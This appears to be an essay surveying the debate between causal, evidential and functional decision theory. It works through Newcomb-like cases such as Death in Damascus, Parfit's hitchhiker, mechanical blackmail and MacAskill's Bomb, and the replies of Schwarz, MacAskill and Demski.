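Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, defends a simpler version of CDT, in which the agent should do whatever is best by her current beliefs, whether or not she has reached equilibrium. If her beliefs change as she deliberates, so does the advice. Armendt sees nothing wrong with that, just as he sees nothing wrong with an adviser who changes her advice as news arrives. An agent who sees where such deliberation leads can "just pick". Armendt's rule is easier to apply than Joyce's method, since finding the equilibrium is hard in complicated problems. But under his rule, two agents who start with the same beliefs may rightly do opposite things because one of them stopped deliberating sooner. Armendt accepts that his rule also permits acts the agent can foresee regretting.

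### The random coin

A causal theorist might reasonably accept a loss as small as a dollar, but more is at stake in a case that Ahmed published in 2014. Fleeing is now free, and for $1 the agent can buy a truly random coin from a stranger and toss it to choose her city. Death can predict whether she will buy the coin, but not how it will land. If she doesn't buy it, he predicts her perfectly, even if she tries to randomise in her head.

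Without the coin she is certain to die, and with it she has an even chance of living. Under both EDT and FDT, buying is worth $499 and not buying is worth nothing. For a CDT agent who gives probability *d* to Death being in Damascus, fleeing is worth $1,000 × *d* and staying is worth $1,000 × (1 − *d*). The two values add up to $1,000, so one is always at least $500. The coin is worth $499 whatever *d* is, so she never buys it. Soares and Levinstein doubt that even committed causal theorists would turn the coin down in real life, though they allow that some other version of CDT might recommend buying it.

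Schwarz says most causal theorists would not agree that CDT gets this case wrong. In his blog post *Dicing with death*, he points out that a CDT agent can't settle on either city, so she remains undecided and something other than reasoning breaks the tie. If Death can't predict how the tie will break, she gets the benefit of the coin without paying for it, and so does better than an EDT agent who pays. If Death can predict both the tie-break and the coin, neither agent escapes.

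This leaves the version that Soares and Levinstein use, in which Death can predict the tie-break but not the coin. Schwarz argues that CDT doesn't recommend remaining undecided, because an undecided agent can be sure she will die, so each of the three options looks better to her than her present state. It doesn't recommend buying the coin either, because if she is sure she will buy it, going straight to Aleppo would give her the same chance of survival and save her a dollar. So CDT permits none of the three options, nor any state of indecision. Schwarz calls this "a little awkward" but sees some appeal in it. If the agent had to give up both arms for the coin instead of a dollar, he says, she might well wonder why she shouldn't just go to Aleppo.

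His reply saves CDT from a bad recommendation only by leaving it with none, even though the agent has to act. He suggests adding a rule for choosing among states that are not equilibria. By the measure he proposes, the best such state is deciding to toss the coin, which is what Soares and Levinstein wanted.

Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, an undergraduate dissertation in the University of Pittsburgh's philosophy of science archive, doubts that the case is coherent. Lu argues that Death can't have learned to predict the agent from her past, since she has never been in this situation before. Simulating her reasoning would only get him to the equilibrium, where even she doesn't know what she will do. This second argument seems to overlook that a process in her brain may break the tie in a way that Death can foresee even though she can't. Soares and Levinstein stipulate something of this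 kind.

Lu also compares two penalty kicks against a goalkeeper who saves 99% of them. The kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of her shot but leaves a small scar. If the goalkeeper watches her until she kicks, she should use it. Lu thinks she shouldn't if he picks a side when she walks onto the pitch and then shuts his eyes, and likens Death to this second goalkeeper. But if he still saves 99% of ordinary shots with his eyes shut, anyone who would buy the coin will also want the gadget. Lu concedes that CDT agents will fare badly if the case is genuine and they can't randomise for free, but blames the situation rather than the theory.

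### Death on Olympus

Soares and Levinstein's own counterexample doesn't depend on how CDT handles instability. The agent can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo, both for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If Death goes to a different place, she becomes immortal, which she values at $1,000. If she dies on Olympus, she gets to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her. Dying there is therefore worth $500 after the cost of the climb, and surviving there is worth −$1. Her payoffs in dollars are:

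| The agent goes to | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Wherever Death is, the agent would be better off going to either city than climbing Olympus, so a CDT agent goes to one of the cities, where Death finds her and she gets nothing. An FDT agent reasons that Death will be wherever her decision function sends her. That makes each city worth nothing and Olympus worth $500, so she climbs. An EDT agent also climbs, but Soares and Levinstein think she does it for the wrong reason, because she would treat any other correlation the same way.

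They say every standard version of CDT forbids the climb, and the only exception they know of is Spohn's one-boxing version. But this generality makes the case less persuasive to a convinced two-boxer, because Olympus resembles Newcomb's problem. In both, the predictor rewards an act that is dominated when his forecast is held fixed. The two-boxer can say that a CDT agent never had a chance to get the $500, since Death was waiting in a city and climbing would have lost her a dollar. The two-boxer must then accept that CDT agents foreseeably leave with nothing, but she already accepts something similar about Newcomb's problem. Unlike in Newcomb's problem, though, the CDT agent in Olympus can't be content with her choice. At equilibrium she thinks each city is worth $500, and as soon as she settles on one, she wishes she had picked the other.

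### Psychopath Button and Murder Lesion

The philosopher Andy Egan published two further cases in 2007 as counterexamples to CDT. In Psychopath Button, the agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like a world without them, but she is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press it, and she very much wants to live. On Joyce's approach, a CDT agent almost certainly refrains. An FDT agent always refrains if being a psychopath is a matter of how one would act in various circumstances, because her decision function then helps determine whether she is one. If psychopathy instead acts on her directly, bypassing her reasoning, Soares and Levinstein would treat the case like Murder Lesion.

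In Joyce's version of Murder Lesion, the agent is aiming a gun at a despot and cares only about her fellow citizens. Killing him is worth 10, shooting and missing is worth −30, and not shooting is worth 0. A fifth of the population has a brain lesion that makes people bolder but also makes their hands shake. Eight in ten people with the lesion would shoot, and they always miss. Only one in ten people without it would shoot, and they always hit.

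At the 20% rate, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. But two thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, so an EDT agent expects about −17 from shooting and refrains. A CDT agent wavers, because leaning towards shooting is evidence that she has the lesion. She reaches equilibrium when she assigns a 25% probability to having it, since shooting is then worth 0.25 × (−30) + 0.75 × 10 = 0, the same as not shooting.

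Soares and Levinstein object that such an agent sometimes shoots even if the correlation is nearly perfect. She then shoots 25% of the time, almost always misses and averages −7.5, whereas someone who never shoots gets 0. They mistakenly say the rate is 25% however strong the correlation is. With the original figures, at equilibrium she shoots about 32% of the time and averages about −5.4, which is still worse than never shooting.

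Armendt replies to Egan's own version, in which the agent loses only 10 if she misses. At first she thinks she probably won't shoot and so probably lacks the lesion, and CDT recommends shooting. Once she expects to shoot, she thinks she probably has the lesion, and CDT recommends refraining. Armendt says that Egan holds CDT to the first recommendation after the beliefs behind it have changed. He adds that stopping at the second recommendation is arbitrary, since an agent who now expects to refrain will again think she probably lacks the lesion. This answers Egan's charge that CDT recommends an act she expects to turn out badly. It doesn't answer the complaint about averages, and it means CDT has no single recommendation for everyone in her position.

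A lesion can't change the output of FDT, which is a mathematical function, so it must affect the agent's behaviour some other way. In the version that Soares and Levinstein work through, everyone has one of two built-in programs. Regardless of what FDT recommends, one program shoots with probability *y* and the other refrains with probability *y*. Otherwise, both follow FDT. The lesion affects only which program a person is likely to have, so FDT's recommendation takes effect with probability 1 − *y*, with or without the lesion. In those cases the chance of a lesion is still 20% and shooting is worth 2, so recommending it adds 2 × (1 − *y*), and FDT agents shoot.

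This is surprising after the complaint that CDT agents do worse than people who never shoot. Soares and Levinstein grant that in their version, too, people who shoot may do worse on average than people who don't, but they say this is due to factors outside FDT's control. That seems right, since the people whose losses pull down the average would have shot whatever FDT recommended, and those who follow its advice gain 2 on average. But two-boxers give much the same defense in Newcomb's problem when they say that the empty box is outside their control.

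Their version also removes the contrast with CDT. The agent's reasoning reaches the same conclusion whether or not she has the lesion, so reaching it is no evidence about whether she has it. A CDT agent who understood this would keep her probability at 20%, calculate that shooting was worth 2, and shoot too. In the version where leaning towards shooting is evidence of the lesion, a CDT agent shoots only some of the time and does worse as a result, but Soares and Levinstein don't work out what an FDT agent would do there.

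## Whether to act against what one can see, and what counts as doing better

In almost every case so far, FDT has recommended the same choice as either CDT or EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares's strongest case for FDT is a problem, adapted from Derek Parfit, in which both CDT and EDT do badly. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal but detects lies with 99% accuracy. For the agent, dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Should she pay once she is in the city?

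A CDT agent doesn't pay, because she is already safe and paying gains her nothing. An EDT agent doesn't pay either, since learning that she had paid would only tell her that she was $1,000 poorer. Both can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them there. An FDT agent pays. If the driver misjudges 1% of each kind of agent, those who would pay lose $10,990 on average and those who would refuse lose $990,000.

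### Two full boxes

In Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills box B if and only if she predicts that the agent would leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. When both boxes are full, CDT and EDT agents take both, and most people think that is right. An FDT agent takes only box B, leaving the visible $1,000 in box A.

Yudkowsky and Soares call this problem precisely equivalent to Parfit's. The driver gives a rescue worth $1,000,000 to people she expects to give up $1,000 afterwards, and the predictor gives $1,000,000 on the same terms. They suspect that people judge the cases differently because of the framing. One story draws attention to the visible money and the other to the threat of death, and a hitchhiker who doesn't pay also betrays someone who saved her life. They conclude that such intuitions deserve little trust. But this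 weakens the hitchhiker as evidence for FDT as much as it weakens the boxes as evidence against it. If people would pay because they feel they owe the driver, their willingness to pay is little evidence about which decision theory is right.

Since an FDT agent doesn't condition on what she sees, she works through the whole problem from the start, including the chance that she never sees a full box B. Let *q* be the probability that she would take both boxes if she found box B empty. Her expected payoffs are:

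One-boxing on full boxes: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × *q* × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10*q*

Two-boxing on full boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × *q* × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990*q*

One-boxing is far better whatever *q* is. (The paper misprints the $10,010. It also prints a formula that conditions on the full box, although the calculation doesn't. If she did condition on it, she would compare $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and take both boxes.)

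### Commitment, information and utility

CDT and EDT agents who knew of the problem in advance would commit themselves to one-boxing. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to make a commitment, it is also rational to act predictably as though one had made it, without the foresight and expense of doing so. They add that an agent using a correct theory should endorse using it. A CDT agent who could rewrite her own reasoning would stop using CDT for future problems of this kind, but would keep it for problems already under way. Joyce and Simon Burgess accept this consequence. A causal theorist can say that a commitment helps because it changes the prediction, while acting as if one had made it cannot affect a prediction already made.

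The second argument starts from a view common among economists, that a fully rational agent never expects to be worse off for learning something. An EDT agent would pay for a blindfold before facing the transparent boxes. If the predictor foresaw the blindfold, she would face the ordinary Newcomb's problem, where she one-boxes and expects $990,000 instead of $11,000. An FDT agent has no use for a blindfold. A CDT agent doesn't either, because she takes both boxes whether or not she can see into them, so here the argument counts only against EDT.

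Yudkowsky and Soares think these arguments get their force from the simpler argument that FDT agents end up richer. FDT agents nearly always find box B full, while the others nearly always find it empty. They say that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, and that it would be strange if parents had to hide the correct theory of rationality from their children. MacAskill replies in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that a parent's hopes should depend on the circumstances. If he knew what was in his daughter's opaque box and she didn't, he would hope that she followed CDT.

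### Refusing blackmail

In the mechanical blackmail problem, a blackmailer has information that would incriminate both her and the agent. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. The agent receives the blackmail letter. CDT and EDT agents pay, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. An FDT agent refuses, because if her decision function outputs "refuse", the blackmailer would probably never have started the program.

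Suppose the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay 0.09% of the time. Agents who would pay always get the letter and lose $1,000. Agents who would refuse lose 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average. So an FDT agent refuses, even while holding a letter that she knows the blackmailer sent by mistake. Above an error rate of 0.1%, she pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as a rate at which she pays, but refusing would then cost only $110. They must mean 0.11%, at which it costs $1,100.)

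Schwarz lowers the demand to $1. His agent faces ruin unless she pays a highly reliable blackmailer, and she is certain that she will never be in such a situation again, so refusing can't deter anyone. He thinks she would be insane to refuse. She might have avoided the threat by being a different kind of person, but she can no longer avoid it.

In 2022, a commenter on Schwarz's blog objected that FDT agents would pay a small enough demand if the blackmailer were fallible. This is true, but it only limits Schwarz's example to very reliable blackmailers. If ruin costs $1,000,000, an FDT agent refuses a $1 demand whenever the blackmailer's error rate is below one in a million, and Schwarz can stipulate an error rate that low. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

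### Bomb

The stakes are much higher in MacAskill's example, Bomb. The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb in Left if and only if the simulation took Right. The predictor left a note saying that she had predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. Her predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion cases.

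CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. An FDT agent compares the two outputs much as she did with the blackmailer. If her function outputs "Right", she almost always pays $100. If it outputs "Left", she burns only when the predictor errs, and otherwise finds Left empty and pays nothing. Let *L* be the dollar equivalent of burning to death. Her expected loss from "Left" is *L* ÷ 10^24, so she takes the bomb unless burning is at least as bad as losing $10^26, which is about a trillion times what the world produces in a year. An agent who thought no sum could make up for such a death would take Right under FDT too. But she would also have to refuse every other tiny risk of a terrible death when taking it would save her $100, which hardly anyone does.

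MacAskill thinks this violates Guaranteed Payoffs, a principle he believes any plausible theory should respect. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what each act would bring her should choose the one that brings the most utility. He adds that a version that requires only near-certainty would also work, in case nobody should ever be completely certain of a fact about the world.

Demski replies that one should judge a choice by the prior probabilities for the whole set-up. By that measure, the odds are a trillion trillion to one that an agent who would take Left does better than one who would take Right. He compares a Left-taker who does find the bomb to a gambler who has lost an excellent bet and complains that it now looks irrational. But the gambler can no longer avoid the loss, whereas the agent can still take Right.

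Demski also thinks that anyone who poses a decision problem should have in mind a regular procedure for putting agents into it. He would judge agents by how they do across all the situations that procedure produces. In game-theoretic terms, he wants the best strategy for the whole game, while a CDT agent wants the best move from her current position, however unlikely she was to reach it.

The blog post *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) develops this comparison by turning Bomb into a ransomware attack. An extortionist can encrypt a company's data and demand $100, but he loses money if the company refuses, so he attacks only companies he expects to pay. A company that never pays will almost never lose its data. On this view, Bomb belongs to an old dispute about whether to honour a commitment that has stopped being beneficial. Critics judge the choice by its one bad outcome,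 while defenders judge the policy behind it. The post questions whether the word "rational" settles which of them is correct. That seems a fair description of the disagreement, but the ransomware story makes refusal look more sensible than it is in Bomb. Real companies also refuse in order to discourage the next attacker, and MacAskill excluded reasons like that by making his agent the last person in the universe.

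### What the simulated agent sees

A commenter on MacAskill's essay pointed out that he never specifies what the simulated agent sees. If the simulated agent sees no bomb in Left, she will take Left. A real agent who finds a bomb there can infer that the predictor made a mistake. Because the prediction didn't depend on how she would respond to a bomb, an FDT agent can take Right. MacAskill's objection therefore works only if the simulated agent sees the bomb.

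If the predictor works by simulating the agent, she can't tell whether she is the simulation. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a 2025 blog post, uses this to deny that she takes Left knowing that she will burn. If she is the simulation, taking Left leads the predictor to leave the box empty, which saves the real agent $100. However, this uncertainty alone doesn't justify taking Left. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to be real or simulated, and treats her choice as separate from her counterpart's. Taking Left then has an even chance of saving someone $100 and an even chance of burning her to death. To prefer Left, she must treat the two choices as one, which causal theorists reject. A commenter on the post also observed that the predictor could study the agent's brain without simulating her. FDT would apparently still recommend Left, but she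 would have little reason to think she might be a simulation.

Commenters also pointed out that no predictor could always leave a truthful note about what the agent was going to do, because the agent could read the note and do the opposite. The transparent Newcomb problem avoids this difficulty because its predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing full boxes. MacAskill's Bomb case needs a similar change, so that the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a bomb, but the objection still applies after that change.

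### Three ways to count utility

Defenders of FDT often reply to these cases that FDT agents get more utility. Whether they do depends on how one counts. If one compares agents who face the same decision, CDT wins easily, since an agent holding the letter about the program loses $1,000 by paying and $1,000,000 by refusing, and an agent who sees two full boxes gets $1,000 more by taking both. Schwarz prefers a test of this kind, applied across a wide range of decision problems no matter how they came about, though he says he can't prove that it is the right one.

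Comparing whole lives gives a different result, because it also counts decisions that agents never have to face. A blackmailer who can predict FDT agents will mostly leave them alone. Schwarz grants that in a world like ours, purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime if they followed FDT. But he points out that this depends on the world, since someone might set out to punish FDT agents.

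MacAskill thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares usually mean the lifetime comparison. He objects that this comparison is about which decision procedure an agent should have, which is a different question from the one CDT and EDT address, since he takes them to be standards for judging acts. The aim in chess is checkmate, but players win by following rules of thumb about openings and the value of rooks. Similarly, the best procedure for a person would be a collection of rough rules, because nobody could carry out the calculations of any of the three theories all day. Demski answers that one can assess something narrower than a whole procedure, namely what the agent's algorithm should output for one set of inputs.

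His own measure is expected utility calculated from the prior probabilities, which is a clear standard wherever the set-up fixes those probabilities, as in mechanical blackmail. But MacAskill finds it striking that the paper never mentions this measure, and Demski agrees that Yudkowsky and Soares "dropped the ball" by not defining a simple setting in which their claim holds. The measure also depends on a claim the critics dispute, that an agent who knows about the bomb should still give weight to the cases where there isn't one.

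### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to problems they informally call fair, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. They concede that no theory can win everywhere, since a mind reader might give $1,000,000 only to people who follow EDT, or only to people who would two-box in Newcomb's problem. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor doesn't care how or why anyone one-boxes. They say they haven't managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival.

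*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026) defends setting unfair problems aside. For every being who rewards only CDT agents, one can imagine another who rewards only FDT agents, so such cases can't favour either theory. The argument is convincing for rewards that depend on the theory itself, but it doesn't show that Newcomb's problem is fair.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit they can't formally define the line between fair and unfair problems. Suppose someone has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on what people do, but an FDT agent always loses because it acts as its copy does, while a CDT or EDT agent might win. They think one should instead test a CDT agent against a copy of a CDT agent, but they don't know how to find the matching problem in general.

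Schwarz's case Procreation raises the same difficulty. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended staying childless, he might well not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So an FDT agent has children and is miserable, while a CDT agent stays childless and is happy. Commenters on Schwarz's post objected that the two agents face different problems, because only the FDT agent's existence is tied to his own choice. If the cases are matched as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, the CDT agent's father followed CDT and would have stayed childless, so the son would probably never have been born. Schwarz can reply that his case specifies a father who followed FDT, and that the CDT agent does better given that father. Whether FDT loses here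 depends on whether the father's theory should vary with the son's, and the informal notion of fairness doesn't settle that.

Schwarz argues more broadly that the notion of a fair problem begs the question. If "depends on" means evidential dependence, EDT will often do best. A causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box, which the agent cannot control. MacAskill agrees that each side can claim the most expected utility, as that side defines it.

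Demski's best answer is that an agent who follows CDT or EDT would often choose FDT over her own theory if she were picking a decision procedure for later problems, whereas an FDT agent would keep FDT. This asymmetry is real, but Demski slightly overstates it for CDT. As Yudkowsky and Soares note, a CDT agent would change how she decides only for predictions not yet made. She would therefore not choose FDT itself, which also tells her to one-box when the prediction has already been made.

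### Good dispositions and different concerns

MacAskill suggests that one can keep what is attractive about FDT by applying CDT to dispositions as well as acts, a view he calls global causal decision theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting may be the right act even though a cooperator is the right kind of person to be, for instance because other people can tell what she is like. Similarly, Parfit's hitchhiker should become someone who pays her debts. When she later pays at the cash machine, her act is irrational but comes from a disposition that was rational to have. The view therefore explains why people admire her without claiming that paying benefits her. Its weakness is that a hitchhiker who is still free to choose gets two verdicts, one on the payment and one on her character. Demski thinks the best procedure should follow the best policy, and the best policy should pick the best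 acts.

Some of FDT's sympathisers come close to MacAskill's view by reading FDT as a theory of commitment. On this reading, an agent resolves once and for all to act in the ways she would have wanted to commit to. If she then takes Left in Bomb, she is keeping a resolution that was worth making, even though keeping it is now bad for her. This makes her behaviour easier to understand, but it doesn't quite match FDT. If the predictor ran the simulation before the agent was born, no resolution of hers could have affected the forecast. Similarly, the man in Procreation could not have influenced his father by resolving to have children.

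Schwarz would keep CDT but change what agents care about. If each prisoner cares about her twin's payoff as much as her own, cooperating is better whatever the twin does. A proud agent who would rather face ruin than give in will refuse blackmail, and a blackmailer who knows this won't blackmail her. Schwarz says that if he wanted to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent who cares about others. She would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise. Pride is less flexible than FDT, though, because a sufficiently proud agent refuses at any error rate, whereas an FDT agent pays the blackmailer once errors are common enough.

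A later exchange under Schwarz's post produced a case that remains a problem even though everyone involved wants the same outcome. Three pilots steer a plane by majority vote, using the same data. There is a tiny chance that cosmic rays have affected one of them, in which case the plane should divert. A pilot's vote matters only if the other two disagree, and a disagreement would suggest that something is wrong. Under CDT, each pilot therefore seems to have reason to vote for diverting, and the plane never reaches its destination. Under EDT they vote to carry on, which Schwarz thinks is intuitively right. He called the case perplexing at first glance and said it seemed to be a Newcomb-type problem that would be relatively easy to set up.
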